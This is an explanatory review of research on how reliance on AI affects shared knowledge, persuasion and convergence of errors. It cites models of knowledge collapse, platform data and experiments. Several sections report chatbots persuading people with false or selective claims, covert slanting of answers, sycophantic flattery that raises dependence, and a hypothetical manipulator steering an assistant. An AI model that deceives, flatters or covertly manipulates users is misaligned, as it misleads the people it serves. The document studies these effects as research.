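Because AI advice that is too precise depletes the stock of shared knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can add random noise to the advice. If the stock has fallen too low, the regulator first blocks the advice until people have rebuilt the stock, then allows it up to the precision with the best long-run payoff. This works only if the stock is still large enough to recover without AI. The policy is also best only when judged by the long-run average payoff, which ignores how people fare while the advice is blocked.

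The margin for error may be small. When a community pools its knowledge very effectively, the best precision approaches 1/α of the critical precision, at which the stock of knowledge collapses. Complete collapse at a finite precision requires α to be below 1.25, so the best precision is then more than 80 per cent of the critical one. A regulator who exceeded the best precision by a quarter would cause the collapse.

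In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that no company has a motive to make its product worse, and that an international limit on accuracy would be hard to define and harder to verify. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, and that pooling human knowledge better would be a far more promising remedy than making AI less precise.

### Are people contributing less?

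The model is purely theoretical, but the paper that presents it cites evidence from two websites. One is Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a fall of about a quarter in the number of questions in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access was restricted. The number continued to fall, and *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports 108,563 new questions in November 2022 and 25,566 in December 2024, a drop of 76.5 per cent.

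AI may not have caused all of that drop. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* argues that the trouble started before AI. It cites layoffs at Stack Overflow's parent company in October 2023, but ChatGPT had been available for almost a year by then. The closure of Yahoo Answers in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, is better evidence.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) followed Stack Overflow from 2020 to 2025 and found that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in topics with a large archive of earlier questions. AI has had the most material to learn from in those topics, which supports the idea that people now ask AI instead. Difficult questions became more common whether the archive was large or small. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that newer users account for most of the site's decline,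 while experienced contributors remain active.

If the lost questions are mostly repeats of beginners' questions, the site has lost less knowledge than one would infer from the raw numbers, because another repeat adds little to the stock. Losing newcomers could still matter later if people become experts by first answering easy questions in public.

Other sites have changed less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent in information-seeking posts on the discussion site Reddit, though it cites an earlier study that found an 8.3 per cent fall in Reddit's advice communities. People may go to Reddit partly for other people's experiences, which a chatbot cannot supply.

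Acemoglu and colleagues, citing Lyu and colleagues, write that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes the same study more cautiously, reporting that readership fell more for recent, popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's output, but that the evidence of reduced editing was weaker. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing as muted, and *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) says that the page-view studies only "loosely suggest" a decrease. Editing matters more than readership for the model, because the encyclopedia loses no content when readers go elsewhere.

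Kallel and El Louadi raise the possibility that programmers are reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and company wikis that researchers cannot see. For the public, this may be almost as bad as if the reasoning had stopped, unless the knowledge comes back through later models or published documentation.

### Elastic effort and AI discoveries

Kallel and El Louadi's main criticism is that collapse depends on elastic effort, which nobody has measured. They expect elasticity to vary a good deal between fields. Licensing, liability, reputation and pride in their work give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well. People may be quicker to give up on tasks that nobody monitors and that they do only as a means to an end. People could also spend the time AI saves on harder problems that add more to public knowledge.

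This is a strong objection to the prediction of a sudden, irreversible collapse, but it does not rule out the slower loss. In the table above, effort has an elasticity of only 1, far below the threshold of 4, and the payoff still falls once the advice becomes too precise. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that when elasticity is low, the best precision is close to the highest that technology can reach. In the original model, however, very precise advice eventually lowers the payoff at any elasticity.

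They also propose testing whether AI's advice gets worse as the stock of shared knowledge falls. That prediction comes from their own simplified version of the model, in which the AI draws on the stock. In the original, the precision of personal advice stays fixed even if general knowledge vanishes, so finding that the advice had stayed good would not refute it.

The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is easier to check, and it is false in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. In 2026, AI systems also proved new mathematical theorems, some of which answered questions that had been open for decades. Once a computer has checked a proof, anyone can build on the theorem, so it belongs in the shared stock of knowledge as much as a human discovery does.

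Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI adds a fixed amount of precision to the general stock of knowledge each period without human help. They call these additions synthetic data and say they are possible in areas such as games, algorithm search and proof checking. The stock then never falls to zero, but more precise personal advice still reduces it.

The extension changes the conclusion more than this suggests. In the invented community, people without AI add about 1.7 units of precision per period. If near-perfect personal advice leads them to stop completely, but AI research adds 0.13 units per period, the stock settles at about 0.66 and the long-run payoff matches that of a community without AI. AI therefore has to replace only about 8 per cent of what people used to contribute to match that payoff, and the community is better off if AI replaces more.

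These numbers are not reassuring for every field. In mathematics, a program can check a result within the formal system, but if a new drug is causing rashes on a particular ward, somebody has to notice and report them. Where checking is slow, AI may mostly restate what people have already written, which adds nothing to X and could spread old mistakes.

### Cheap knowledge that leaves out the unusual

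In the model of knowledge collapse, general knowledge is a single number, so it can shrink but cannot become narrower. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) instead represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to buy a sample from the full distribution, buy a cheaper one from an AI, or do nothing. The AI's samples never come from the tails. Public knowledge is an estimate of the distribution based on the latest 100 samples, and people profit when their sample moves that estimate closer to the truth.

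People in Peterson's model can protect themselves, because rare knowledge becomes more profitable to find as it gets scarcer, and those who notice will pay the higher price for full samples. Peterson found that they often notice too late. He measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 if AI samples were no cheaper than full ones, 0.22 if they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 if they were half the price.

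These results are for an AI that omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, or roughly four tenths of all knowledge. When it omitted only knowledge beyond two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The results also depend on generational turnover, because each new generation takes the knowledge it inherits as the full range of what there is to know and searches only within that range. Without this turnover, public knowledge lost some of its tails but did not keep narrowing.

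People can pass on a model's views even in text they write themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about the ones it lists. The same problem arises when journalists all rely on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### Why copying may leave a group no better off

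A model from the study of cultural evolution gives another reason to doubt that easier access to answers helps a society in the long run. In 1988 Alan Rogers modelled a population in a changing environment, where some individuals make the effort to learn for themselves and others copy without that effort. Copiers do better than learners while copying is rare. As copying spreads, fewer individuals discover what has changed, and more of what is copied is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than learners, and the population is then no better off than if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

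*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI that learns from the whole population, and the paradox remains. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) derives exact formulas for a similar case. In this model, a right answer is worth 1, and people can either find it themselves at cost c or ask an AI at almost no cost. They then write down what they believe, and the next AI trains on this text.

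Suppose c is 0.3, so that people who find things out earn 0.7. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, asking pays better, and more people ask. Less of the text they write is then new, so the next AI is more out of date. This continues until the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone earns 0.7, just as they did without it. The share of people who must keep learning for themselves is

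u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

where u is the share of facts that change between one AI and the next. If u is 5 per cent, the share is about 12 per cent. If AI directly writes half of all the text, it doubles to about 25 per cent.

The paradox weakens when learning is harder for some people than for others. In one of Le's examples, the cost of learning ranges from 0 to 0.6 across people, and the AI raises the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.84, with the gains going to those who find learning hardest.

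It disappears if checking takes little effort. When people can test the AI's answer for a 0.05 reduction in payoff, and look for the truth themselves if the answer is wrong, the average payoff rises to 0.93. Collins and colleagues also found that overriding the AI's bad answers helped the population, but telling people in advance when not to consult it did not. Both results assume that people are willing and able to check, but over-reliance is largely a failure to check.

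Collins and colleagues then made checking harder to sustain by cutting a person's chance of learning successfully alone by 10 per cent each time they learned from the AI. The population ended up knowing less. When people could also learn from one another, at a higher penalty, the population gradually abandoned the AI and recovered. Nobody in the simulation had to notice the problem for this to happen, because less successful individuals died more often and newcomers inherited the survivors' habits. Real people would have to recognise that they were losing a skill, or have institutions that recognised it for them.

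### When models learn from models

Copying also loses knowledge when one AI trains on another's output, which causes model collapse. If a rare word does not appear in the text a model generates, the next model cannot learn it or pass it on. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before. After twelve generations, the training text had lost four fifths of its rare words. Making 30 per cent of each generation's text fresh human writing kept the number of rare words at 75 per cent of its starting level, and keeping all the earlier text prevented any loss.

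Even information that is copied perfectly goes out of date when the facts change. In another of Le's experiments, a small language model learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, and 40 per cent of them moved between one generation of models and the next. When 30 per cent of the text was fresh and each model built on the one before, the models gave a former home for 21 per cent of the people. Models that learned only from fresh text did so for at most 3 per cent.

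Using several different models may slow the decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. They then pooled the models' output, divided it among them again and retrained them, repeating this for ten rounds. A single model did best for the first few rounds because it had the most text, but it then deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average performance over the ten rounds. Sixteen models did badly at first because each had little text, but they improved as the rounds went on.

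The best number of models kept rising when Hodel and West continued for 20 rounds, and larger models benefited more from variety. However, their experiment involved no people, and the models differed because each had trained on separate text. The six models in Hewitt and colleagues' study had similar influence, which suggests that competing chatbots that learn from much the same web pages may offer less protection.

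### Putting people, models and archives together

Two models link people's skills to the quality of what AI learns. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) tracks the size and quality of an online archive, the skill of an AI that trains on it, the skill of the people who use both, and how often they consult the AI. In the model, less skilled people consult the AI more often, which adds more AI text to the archive, subject to a gate that represents moderators.

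Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulations include a comparison close to the four conditions needed to measure an interaction. The system grew healthily when people wrote most of the archive and learned mainly from it. When AI wrote most of the archive, quality declined and human skill stalled. When people still wrote most of it but learned mainly from AI, their skill stagnated. With both changes together, the archive, the AI and the people all got worse, and the number of questions rose sharply. This looks like amplification, but Nettasinghe and Zhao only describe the curves and do not calculate whether the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms.

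They also report that a stricter gate prevents the collapse. But in that run, AI's capacity to add text was only slightly greater than people's, compared with ten times as great in the worst case, so the improvement may not be due to the gate alone.

When Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted part of the model to Wikipedia, the coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 before ChatGPT to 0.22 afterwards, while the coefficient for AI rose from almost 0 to 0.96. They used Wikipedia's page views to represent demand for AI rather than counting AI-written articles, so the fit mainly shows that the number of new pages came to follow page views more closely and the number of active editors less closely.

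Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use just three variables: human ability, the quality of data and the capability of AI. Human ability H changes at the rate

a(1 − u) − b u H + r

where u is the share of thinking that people offload, a and b set the speeds of growth and decay, and r stands for outside help such as education. Human ability raises the quality of data, which improves the AI. More offloading and a more capable AI put more synthetic text into the data, which harms both.

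Wu and colleagues report a critical level of offloading beyond which a healthy state becomes unstable and the system degenerates, but the equations they simulate produce only a gradual decline as offloading rises. For any fixed level of offloading above zero, the equations are linear and have one resting point, which is always stable and gets steadily worse at higher levels. They also describe the end state as one of low diversity, but no variable in the model measures diversity. They present the work as conceptual, not as a validated account of society.

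### Which effects each model contains

A manipulator is easy to add to the model of knowledge collapse. Suppose the manipulator secretly shifts the AI's personal advice by 1 unit. In the invented community, advice with a precision of 1 has a weight of about 0.48 in a person's final guess, and the shift lowers the chance of a right personal guess from 85 to 76 per cent. With a precision of 3, the weight is about 0.75 and the chance falls from 95 to 69 per cent. The manipulator gains mostly because people trust accurate advice more, and only slightly because they make less effort themselves.

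No model in the following table combines a deliberate manipulator with both over-reliance and homogenisation. The model of AI-rewritten posts by Tsirtsis and colleagues comes closest, but the people in it do not choose how much to use the AI and never lose the ability to check it.

| Model | Persuasion or manipulation | Reliance | Homogenisation | Deliberate persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge collapse (Acemoglu and colleagues) | None; advice is honest | Yes, but never excessive | Not measured | No |
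| Narrowing knowledge (Peterson) | None | Yes; people choose cheaper AI samples | Yes; rare knowledge disappears | No |
| Rogers' paradox (Collins and colleagues; Le) | None | Yes; Collins adds loss of skill | Only in Le's training experiments | No |
| People, AI and archive (Nettasinghe and Zhao) | None | Yes | Not measured | No |
| Co-evolution (Wu and colleagues) | None | Yes; set from outside | Asserted, not measured | No |
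| Several language models (Hodel and West) | None | None; no people | Yes; number of models varies | No |
| Lock-in (Qiu and colleagues) | AI sways beliefs unintentionally | Yes; people count evidence twice | Yes; everyone can share one error | No |
| AI aggregator (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) | AI sways beliefs unintentionally | Yes; fixed for each person | People converge with or without AI | No |
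| Sycophantic chatbot (Chandra and colleagues) | Yes; selective or invented evidence | Yes; unsuspecting users trust too much | No; one user at a time | Only a flatterer with no aim of its own |
| Rewritten posts (Tsirtsis and colleagues) | Yes; hidden slant | No choice of how much to use AI | Yes; posts move towards one view | Possible, if an operator sets the slant |

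## Does relying on AI make people easier to persuade?

In the mathematical models, the modeller chooses how much weight people give an AI's answers, and a manipulator does more damage when that weight is larger. Only experiments can show whether real people become easier to persuade as they rely more on AI. Researchers have often measured how much a conversation with an AI changes the average person's views, but they have seldom compared people who rely on AI with people who don't.

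### How far a conversation moves people

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved their ratings by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of their effect remained.

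*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also led by Hackenburg, compared newer models with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average. The AI won over 48 per cent of the participants who began by opposing the side it argued for, while the different groups of human persuaders won over between 24 and 34 per cent. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, talking to the AI raised their donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

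The influence of a single conversation mostly fades. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. But someone who consults the same assistant every day could hear the same message many times, so reliance might increase an AI's total influence even if it made no single conversation more persuasive.

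Velez and colleagues found little sign of such a build-up in their field experiment. Eight weeks of covert argument moved views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on payments of $1,500 a month, those effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. However, the covert arguments were short. Conversations that mentioned basic income contained a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

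Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The contest with human experts suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

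If ordinary participants, many of them using the chatbot for the first time, already accept false claims almost as readily as true ones, that is bad for accuracy. But it also weakens the argument that over-reliance makes manipulation easier by reducing people's scrutiny, because they have less scrutiny to lose.

### When an assistant is wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests whether experience with an AI changes its power to persuade. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their minds.

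In the first four conversations, which established the AI's track record, a helpful assistant argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the participant's own answer. Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in only some versions of the experiment. The table gives the percentage who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

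| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback on right answers | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Their most confident right answer | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Their most confident right answer | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | One they were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

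Experiment 3 was the hardest test for the AI, because it always had to talk people out of a correct answer, and they were 95 per cent confident in that answer on average. With feedback, the helpful assistant, which had been right four times, succeeded 67 per cent of the time, and the unhelpful one, which had been wrong four times in a row, succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

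Participants without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. But they did not conclude that the assistant was unreliable, and they treated its next argument as if it had made no errors. Feedback did not fully protect people either. Participants in Experiment 1 rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it still persuaded 61 per cent of them. They were also unsure whether it had made mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

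Jones and colleagues found that trust in AI "is lost rather than gained", although they had expected people to begin warily and come to trust an assistant as it proved reliable. In Experiment 4, the AI won 83 per cent of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any track record. After four correct answers, all confirmed by feedback, it won 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. In Experiment 1, by contrast, the mixed assistant's success rate fell from 77 to 54 per cent over the first four conversations, and the unhelpful one's fell from 56 to 35 per cent. Experiment 2, which gave participants no feedback, showed no clear trend for any of the assistants.

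Some evidence suggests that a good record can add some trust if people know it is good. In Experiment 4, the AI was usually right in the first conversation but only half the time in the last, which made the last a harder test. A fairer comparison puts the rise at 74 to 90 per cent, although that result weakened when the researchers calculated it another way. Experiment 3 also suggests this effect, as the helpful assistant misled 67 per cent of people when feedback had confirmed its record, but 38 per cent when it had not.

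High initial persuasiveness is also not quite the same as high trust, because people seem to respond to an AI's explanations at least as much as to the fact that it is an AI. In Experiment 3, a one-line message giving the AI's answer without reasons persuaded only 17 per cent of people, while a conversation persuaded 42 per cent. Across all the conversations in Experiment 4, including those in which the two sides already agreed, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent. But the human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question. Even when arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI.

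These results do not support one of the amplification view's three mechanisms, that using AI by itself makes people steadily more persuadable. The other two remain possible. Where an AI already succeeds 83 per cent of the time, more use could not raise that rate much. A manipulator might therefore mislead new users almost as easily as long-standing ones, and the harm could be large from the start without growing.

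Two mechanisms remain. First, a manipulator who controls an accurate assistant could exploit the trust it has earned. This would not require over-reliance, because people have good reason to trust an assistant whose answers they have confirmed to be right. Second, people who have stopped checking an assistant's answers seldom discover its errors, so they miss evidence that would reduce their trust. On this second account, reliance keeps trust from falling but does not raise it.

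People may see little evidence of chatbots' errors in ordinary use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. When a chatbot's answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it, the user checked or challenged it 28.7 per cent of the time. About 32 per cent of those answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. Checking here means asking the chatbot for evidence or whether it is sure, which gives the user no independent feedback. The records do not show what people looked up elsewhere.

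Jones and colleagues' experiments each lasted a single session, and the first three used psychology students. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, and the questions were puzzles that few people have strong feelings about. Hundreds of conversations over several years might build a kind of trust that five short ones cannot.

### Do trusting and frequent users move further?

Velez and colleagues' experiment ran longer and dealt with a political subject. During the four weeks before the covert persuasion began, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, so familiarity may slowly build trust. The covert arguments then had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 on the others.

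If the difference between trusting and distrustful users is real, trust nearly triples the effect. But if trust made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large 38 per cent of the time. The effect also looked larger among the chatbot's heaviest users, though most differences between groups in the study were too uncertain to interpret. An experiment of the same design would need about 26,000 people, roughly ten times as many as this one, to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size between trusting and distrustful users.

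Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured trust, persuasion and reliance in the same 407 people. Participants read that a fictional city planned to build a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided and rated again. Yazan and colleagues counted the fall in confidence as persuasion and a change of decision as reliance.

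The researchers also varied the assistant's style. Some participants got a warm assistant that used praise and emojis, some got explanations that referred to their job or hobbies, and some got both. Either feature alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, while the two together left it about as persuasive as a plain assistant. Although these features changed people's confidence in the experts, they had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every version, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

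An assistant learns more about people the longer they use it, so regular users would be at greater risk if that knowledge made it much more persuasive. But tailoring has a weak effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a model's arguments never added more than one point. According to Yazan and colleagues, a series of studies by Lin and colleagues at first identified personalisation as the most effective strategy for political chatbots. When Lin and colleagues added a group that received untailored answers, they found no significant difference.

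Trust was more clearly linked to both outcomes. People who thought the assistant was competent (competent trust) lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. People who felt more secure and comfortable with the assistant (emotional trust) lost less confidence in the experts. Frequent chatbot users scored higher on both kinds of trust. Multiplying the standardised estimates along each path from frequent use to persuasion gives about +0.05 through competent trust and about −0.05 through emotional trust. On these figures, the two paths cancel out, and frequent users are no easier to persuade overall.

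Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after people had made their final decision, so some participants may have rated the assistant as competent because it had convinced them. Persuasion and reliance were also both results of the same conversation, so although the experiment shows that different factors can affect each, it cannot show that people who already relied on AI were easier to persuade.

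### Does less effort mean less resistance?

Relying on AI could also make people easier for any source to persuade, if it left them less able or willing to think an argument through. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments on ability and persistence, for which the researchers recruited 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, and some could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

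| Task | Solved: after using AI / without AI throughout | Skipped: after using AI / without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with access to AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the gap in performance shrank to 6 percentage points, while the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Most of the decline was among people who said they had asked the AI for direct answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who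 had never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The paper suggests that this loss of persistence could reinforce itself. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, working alone starts to feel slow, which makes people more likely to use the AI next time. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not show whether this cycle develops or how long the effect lasts.

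No one tried to persuade the participants either, so it is only an inference that people who make less effort are easier to persuade. Other results make it plausible. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire that included items on need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy and engage in hard thinking. The AI's success fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. People who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade. If effort protects people from persuasion more than knowledge does, we should worry more about people making less effort.

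A rough calculation suggests that the effect would be small. In the three experiments on AI help, solving and skipping rates worsened by between 0.1 and 0.45 standard deviations. If need for cognition fell by as much, the AI's success rate would rise by less than 2 percentage points. By comparison, the helpful and unhelpful assistants differed by 46 points when people had feedback. Need for cognition is also a lasting trait, and nobody has shown that using AI reduces it.

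A loss of confidence might do more damage. Jones and colleagues' statistical model predicts that an AI will talk people out of a right answer 82 per cent of the time if they are 50 per cent confident in it, and 60 per cent of the time if they are 90 per cent confident. Unsure people found falsehoods about as persuasive as truths, but confident people found falsehoods clearly less persuasive. Someone who always asks an AI may never learn how much they could work out alone, and may doubt even their correct beliefs. No experiment described here has tested whether regular use has this effect.

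### Do flattery and persuasion bring people back?

The loop requires people to use an AI more after it flatters or persuades them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with live conversations in which sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning to the AI by about half a point on the rating scale. It also increased their trust in the AI, made them surer that they were in the right and made them less inclined to repair the relationship they had discussed. Flattery can therefore make people want to rely on an AI more, at least straight after a conversation, but the study did not measure whether they came back.

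It is less clear that flattery helps an AI change people's minds. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. In some conversations the model took the position that feminism had gone too far, in some that it had not gone far enough, and in others it had no assigned position. Opinions moved towards whichever position the model took, and moved in a feminist direction even when it had no assigned position. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, but sycophancy had no association with how far opinions moved. It mainly affected how people experienced the conversation. However, the researchers had few conversations without sycophancy to use as a comparison.

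Jones and colleagues, whose assistants flattered less consistently, did find a connection between flattery and persuasion. When the AI flattered people in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the connection may have other causes, such as the AI responding warmly to people who already seemed receptive.

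An AI that only agrees with its users would do little for a manipulator who wants to change their minds. But Frantzi and colleagues distinguish the position an AI takes from how it talks, and an AI can praise someone's insight while arguing against their view. People might keep using such an AI even as it changes their beliefs. To test this, researchers would have to measure whether the same people change their opinions and whether they keep using the AI.

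Obvious persuasion probably makes people use a chatbot less. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, even covert arguments made people slightly less willing to continue with the chatbot. People rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a neutral chat, compared with 0.12 for the covert arguments. The researchers also used a reward model, software that predicts which answers people will prefer, to score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the covert replies scored higher.

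But people can enjoy talking to a persuasive AI. In the charity experiment, participants found the AI more enjoyable and empathetic than the professional canvassers, even though it was openly asking for money. Whether persuasion increases or reduces later use may depend on whether people see it as help or pressure.

### A study that would settle the point

*Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of four models and had them discuss the same topic with it, such as climate change or health misinformation, over four weeks. This design can show whether influence grows over repeated conversations. But every participant talked to an AI, so the study cannot show whether they were easier to persuade than people who had not.

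To find out whether reliance makes people easier to persuade, researchers would have to vary people's reliance themselves and then test the effect of the same attempt at persuasion. They could randomly assign half the participants to use an assistant for most of their everyday questions for several months, and the other half to go without one. At the end, half of each group would have a persuasive conversation and half a neutral one, giving the four conditions needed to calculate an interaction between reliance and persuasion. If some of the regular users also received frequent reports of the assistant's errors, the study could test whether feedback protects people over months as it did over five conversations.

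Some of the persuasive arguments should be true and others false, because people who became more open to good arguments would not be worse off. The researchers should record people's decisions as well as their opinions, count how often they later choose to use the assistant, and survey everyone again after several months.

Suppose that months of relying on AI raised the effect of an open conversation by a quarter, from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.45. Judging by the precision of Velez and colleagues' estimates, such a study would have a good chance of detecting the difference with about 4,000 people, though comparing true arguments with false ones would require more people.

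Studies should also vary the source of the arguments. If regular users gave in more easily only to the assistant they knew, trust would be the likely reason, and seeing evidence of its errors might restore their caution. If they also gave in more easily to an unfamiliar AI or a human stranger, they would probably have lost some of their ability or willingness to examine arguments, and switching to another assistant would not help.

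## Does consulting the same models make views and errors converge?

Even if relying on AI doesn't make anyone easier to persuade, it could leave many people wrong about the same things. The argument for this depends on three claims: AI models resemble one another, the people who use them come to resemble one another, and the group therefore knows less. Each claim could be true without the next. Users might catch the mistakes that models share, or they might write more alike but still hold different beliefs. If their beliefs did converge, they might converge on the truth.

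### How similar the models' mistakes are

Concern about shared systems is older than chatbots. In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed "algorithmic monoculture", the use of one algorithm by many institutions. If every employer in a town screens applicants with the same faulty program, they will all wrongly reject the same people. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites later work showing that shared systems can produce correlated errors in practice. With chatbots, even people who choose different ones may get the same wrong answers.

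Consulting AI models on questions of Colombian law would often make views and errors converge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, whereas two models picking among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time.

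For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. The vote beat 11 of the models but not the best one, which scored 90.5 per cent. If models with these accuracies had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Flawed questions account for part of that gap. Among the ten hardest, two referred to a document that the models had not received, and one contained an option that contradicted itself.

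More accurate models may resemble one another more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another, and reports that accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. That does not mean that they share more errors in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

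p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3. Both accept the same 8.8 per cent, so the second model misses 44 per cent of the first one's errors. If two better models each accept 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.6, both accept the same 3.1 per cent, but the second misses 62 per cent of the first one's errors. As models improve, shared errors can therefore become rarer but harder to discover by asking another AI.

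Using a second AI from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models from five families, and read some of the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors in these verdicts from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method of reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

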